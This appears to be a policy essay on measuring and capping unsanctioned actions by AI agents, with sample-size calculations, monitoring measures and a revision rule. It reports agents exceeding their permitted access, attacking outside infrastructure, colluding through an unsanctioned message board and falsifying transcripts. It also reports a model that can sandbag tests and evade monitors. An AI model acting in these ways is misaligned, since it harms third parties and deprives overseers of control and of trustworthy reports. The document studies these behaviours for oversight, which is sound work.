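An AI system screens each sampled run, and staff from outside the team that ran the agent classify whatever the system flags. The judge settles disputes and decides every case that might be serious. Lim and Neo's scoring also marks borderline verdicts as tough calls. In this example, tough calls count against the developer unless the judge rules them out, and the developer publishes how many there were.

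It must publish counts as well as percentages. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that 0 per cent, reported without the number of trials or the rounding, may not mean zero events. In a sample of 30,000 runs, "0.0 per cent" could mean up to 14 affected runs.

### A baseline from the AI Security Institute

Few organisations have published counts that could serve as a baseline. One is the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests frontier models. Its *Incident Report* from August 2026 describes 122 runs of a cyber security exercise. In 10 of them, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

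Unsanctioned actions occurred in 10 of the 122 runs, or 8.2 per cent. The Wilson interval, a standard way to estimate the uncertainty in a proportion, gives a 95 per cent range of about 4.5 to 14.4 per cent. The 10 runs contained 19 unsanctioned actions, so counting actions instead of runs would nearly double the figure. Nine of the 10 runs were among the 43 by Anthropic's Mythos 5, and one was among the 35 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The other five models had none in a combined 44 runs.

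A developer should not expect a rate like this in normal use. AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards to measure the most the models could do. Nobody had explicitly told the agents to leave outsiders alone. The exercise was hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not succeed within the rules. In other runs, the agent had everything it needed and overstepped anyway.

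OpenAI later built a test to measure how often a model compromises infrastructure during the kind of evaluation that led to the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold under the instructions and controls it uses for customers. A hundredfold reduction in AISI's figure would give about 1 run in 1,200. The two tests measured different things, so this is only a hint that a first-stage target of 1 in 1,000 is neither too easy nor unrealistic. The developer would need six months of its own data before committing to any level.

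### The supporting measures

Each of the five supporting measures addresses a way the headline measure could improve, or look good, without the agents becoming safer. A result beyond the level in the last column leads to an early review.

| Supporting measure | Failure of the headline it would reveal | Level for an early review |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring coverage: share of all runs recorded in full, for each kind of work | Agents overstep where nobody is counting | Below 99% for any kind of work |
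| Detection rate: share of staged violations that reviewers catch | The rate falls because reviewers miss more | Below 70% |
| Audited sample: 1,000 runs that the judge checks against separate system logs | Records are false, or staff have misclassified events | More than 10 runs with errors |
| Time to detection, from the action to a human response | Violations are rare, but nobody stops them in time | Over 30 minutes for any serious event |
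| Legitimate tasks wrongly blocked or left unfinished | The rate falls because the agents do less | A rise of 2 percentage points |

Developers don't currently disclose what share of their internal agent activity they monitor, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026). Even a high overall share can mislead. OpenAI had reported that less than 0.1 per cent of traffic went unmonitored, but its monitors did not run on the evaluations behind the Hugging Face attack. The coverage measure therefore has a separate figure for each kind of work.

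An audit of 1,000 runs is good at finding common faults but can easily miss rare ones. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), on the same attack, found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated. At that rate, the audit would contain about 70 such cases. But if reviewers had missed 15 violations among 30,000 runs, the audit would contain none of them about 60 per cent of the time. The judge therefore also plants staged violations, as in the sabotage test that Chan and colleagues propose, though these may be easier to spot than real ones.

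The 30-minute limit comes from OpenAI's new practice. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The agents in AISI's tests acted between 25 and 28 July before general security monitoring noticed them. At OpenAI, agents regained internet access on 8 July, but the alert that exposed their activity did not come until 19 July.

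The last measure guards against the easiest way to reduce unauthorised actions, which is to build agents that refuse to do much. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) reports an "overstep rate", the share of runs in which an agent acted on the wrong target or exceeded its scope. It also reports the share of runs in which the agent neither overstepped nor finished the job.

### How many runs each stage needs

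The first stage is a rate below 1 in 1,000 in the second half of 2027, and the second is a rate below 1 in 10,000 in the second half of 2028. If the true rate is p and the judge examines n independent runs, the chance that none is affected is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, the judge needs enough clean runs to bring that chance down to 5 per cent when p is 0.001. That takes 2,995 clean runs, as *R-BED* (2026) also calculates, and 1 in 10,000 takes 29,956. A common shortcut, the rule of three, divides 3 by the number of clean runs to get the approximate upper limit on the rate at 95 per cent confidence.

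These are the smallest samples that could show success, and a developer that deserved to pass would often fail. A developer with a true rate of 1 in 2,000, half the first-stage limit, would have only a 22 per cent chance of completing 3,000 runs with no affected runs. A larger sample that allows some affected runs is fairer. The table gives the chance of passing each of three tests, all of which wrongly pass a developer at the limit no more than 5 per cent of the time.

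| True rate | 3,000 runs, none affected | 10,000 runs, at most 4 affected | 30,000 runs, at most 20 affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 (the limit) | 5% | 3% | 4% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 22% | 44% | 92% |
| 1 in 5,000 | 55% | 95% | Over 99% |

The third test is the best choice for the first stage. The judge declares the stage met if 20 or fewer runs are affected, and missed if 40 or more are, because at that point the rate is above the limit with similar confidence. From 21 to 39, the verdict is "not shown". Setting these bands in advance prevents an argument about whether 23 affected runs counts as a pass.

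The numbers are also correct only if reviewers find every violation. If reviewers catch 80 per cent of the staged violations, the judge should assume that they also miss a fifth of the real ones, and lower the pass mark from 20 to 15.

For the second stage, keeping the same chances requires ten times as many runs, or 300,000. A large developer has that many, but somebody has to review them. METR used roughly $400,000 of computing credits on the Hugging Face investigation. Its main material was about 1,300 transcripts, so the credits came to about $300 per transcript. Those transcripts were extremely long and the money also paid for experiments, so ordinary runs would cost far less to review. Even at $10 each, reviewing the second stage's runs would cost $3 million every half-year.

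### Agents that act together

All these calculations assume that runs are independent. The Hugging Face incident shows how badly this assumption can fail. According to METR, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents that were meant to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them came to share an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 joined one attack.

Suppose there were 30,000 agents in all. The 700 attackers would then be 2.3 per cent of the total, and the usual formula would give a range of 2.2 to 2.5 per cent. That range is too narrow, because the formula assumes that each agent decided independently, and the 700 did not. Another 30,000 agents might include no attackers or several thousand, depending on whether a few of them found a way to communicate.

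The agents' actions also had a common cause. OpenAI found that 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board came from a group of 198 that none of its models had ever solved. Similarly, some agents in AISI's exercise used what earlier ones had left behind, and AISI warns that the 19 actions "were not separate incidents". The range of 4.5 to 14.4 per cent for its baseline, which treats them as separate, is therefore too narrow. Repeated attempts at a single task raise the same problem, which *Limits of Statistical Assurance* notes in several developers' published results.

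Survey statisticians handle a milder version of this with a rough correction. If runs come in batches of m, and ρ is the correlation between runs in the same batch, then n runs are worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Take 30,000 clean runs in 300 batches of 100. A correlation of only 0.05 reduces them to about 5,000, enough to support a rate below roughly 1 in 1,700 but nowhere near 1 in 10,000. If every batch behaved as one, there would be just 300 independent observations. The judge should therefore draw a few runs from each of many batches. No formula can correct for agents that start communicating across batches, because the correlation then depends on something that has never happened before.

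A developer with many runs could also pass the first stage despite a large attack. In a half-year with 3 million runs, 700 attackers would be about 1 run in 4,300. A sample of 30,000 would contain about seven of them, few enough to pass. The target therefore needs a second condition, that a developer cannot meet any stage in a half-year with a serious incident, even if the incident is not in the sample. All actions that share a cause count as one incident, so the Hugging Face attack would count once. The developer also publishes the number of incidents and how many runs the largest involved.

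This condition is harsh because a single event can outweigh 3 million runs. It also gives staff a strong reason to classify a serious incident as merely significant, so the judge decides how to classify it.

### The revision rule

A committee of the developer's board may change the target, under these rules:

- The committee reviews the target every January and July. It may not loosen a level in the last three months before the result is due.
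- An early review begins within 30 days of a serious incident, a supporting measure passing its level in the table, or the release of a model that can complete tasks twice as long as the best model at the last review.
- To tighten the target, the committee needs evidence that the target leaves out a real risk. A good result is not enough.
- To loosen it, the committee needs evidence that something significant has changed since it set the level, or that the measure tracks the wrong thing. The judge must publish advice first, and the change takes effect after 90 days. Cost and competition are not grounds.
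- When a measure changes, reviewers apply the old and new versions to the same runs for six months.
- The developer lists every change, including its direction and any request the committee refused, and keeps all earlier versions online.

The rules for loosening the target resemble the British tests for amending a carbon budget. Reviews are six months apart because agents improve quickly. If the length of task they can complete doubled every six months, a committee that met once a year would find agents handling tasks four times as long as at its last meeting. AISI says it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough". Frequent reviews would normally strengthen the ratchet effect, but announcing both stages at the outset and ruling out good results as a reason to tighten the target should limit this.

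The judge decides whether the developer has met a stage but can't change the target. Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators work continuously inside the company, publish detailed reports at least quarterly, and keep editorial control. The developer could redact sensitive information, but the evaluators would disclose whether the redactions affected their conclusions.

Even a good judge needs protection from the developer. METR took no payment from OpenAI for its investigation, but it acknowledges that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future affected its judgment calls in drafting and editing, though it stands by its conclusions. Giving the judge a fixed term and access rights that the developer can't withdraw would make such calls easier.

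### One revision, with numbers

In the second half of 2027, the judge finds 14 affected runs in the sample of 30,000 and no serious incident, so the developer has met the first stage. At the January 2028 review, the judge reports that some agents have been leaving messages for agents on unrelated tasks. Reviewers had not counted these messages because the permission list treated any shared folder as open to all agents. The Hugging Face incident showed that this is a real risk, so the committee tightens the definition, and the six-month overlap begins.

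Reviewers apply both definitions to the same 300,000 runs. The old definition gives 45 affected runs, or about 1 in 6,700. The new one gives 105, or about 1 in 2,900. In July the company's managers argue that the wider definition makes the target of 1 in 10,000 unfair, and ask for 1 in 2,500 instead.

They have a point about the measure. The new definition catches 2.3 times as many runs as the old one, so a limit of 1 in 10,000 under the old definition corresponds to about 1 in 4,300 under the new one. Because of chance variation, the true equivalent could be between about 1 in 3,400 and 1 in 5,200. But the proposed limit of 1 in 2,500 is well outside that range, and the agents are already doing better than 1 in 2,500. The judge advises against the proposal, and the committee refuses it.

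Instead, the committee keeps the original promise of 1 in 10,000 on the old definition for the second half of 2028. It adds a limit of 1 in 4,300 on the new definition for the same period, and 1 in 10,000 a year later. The published list therefore has a wider definition, two added limits and a refused request. The developer will probably miss the original target, since it had 45 affected runs and the pass mark is 20. It would then have to report the miss, which it could have avoided if the committee had replaced the old measure.

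### Rare catastrophes

A developer that met both stages would still not have shown that its agents can't cause a catastrophe. With 6 million runs a year, a rate of 1 in 10,000 allows 600 affected runs. Unlike a nuclear regulator, the developer can't use that number to estimate the risk of disaster.

Counting clean runs can't settle the question directly either. Showing that catastrophes happen in fewer than one run in a billion would take 3 billion clean runs, which this developer would need 500 years to collect. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) presents a general version of this limit. For any fixed maximum number of approximately independent trials, there is a rate of harm below which finding no harm is not informative evidence of safety. Each new model also starts without a record, and the agents may change several times before the developer has collected enough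 runs.

The most dangerous behaviour may also have a different cause from the common kind. Lim and Neo distinguish overeagerness, where an agent goes too far in trying to do what the user wants, from scheming or sabotage, where it works towards some other goal. Most of the events in this target would probably be overeagerness. Better training could nearly eliminate them without affecting a scheming agent that behaved perfectly until it had one good opportunity. Monitoring might miss such an agent too. Charnock and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that its Astra model can, when told to, deliberately do badly in tests and evade even monitors built to detect this. The developer would still need strict limits on what its agents can access, and if-then commitments for models whose capabilities make a single failure intolerable.
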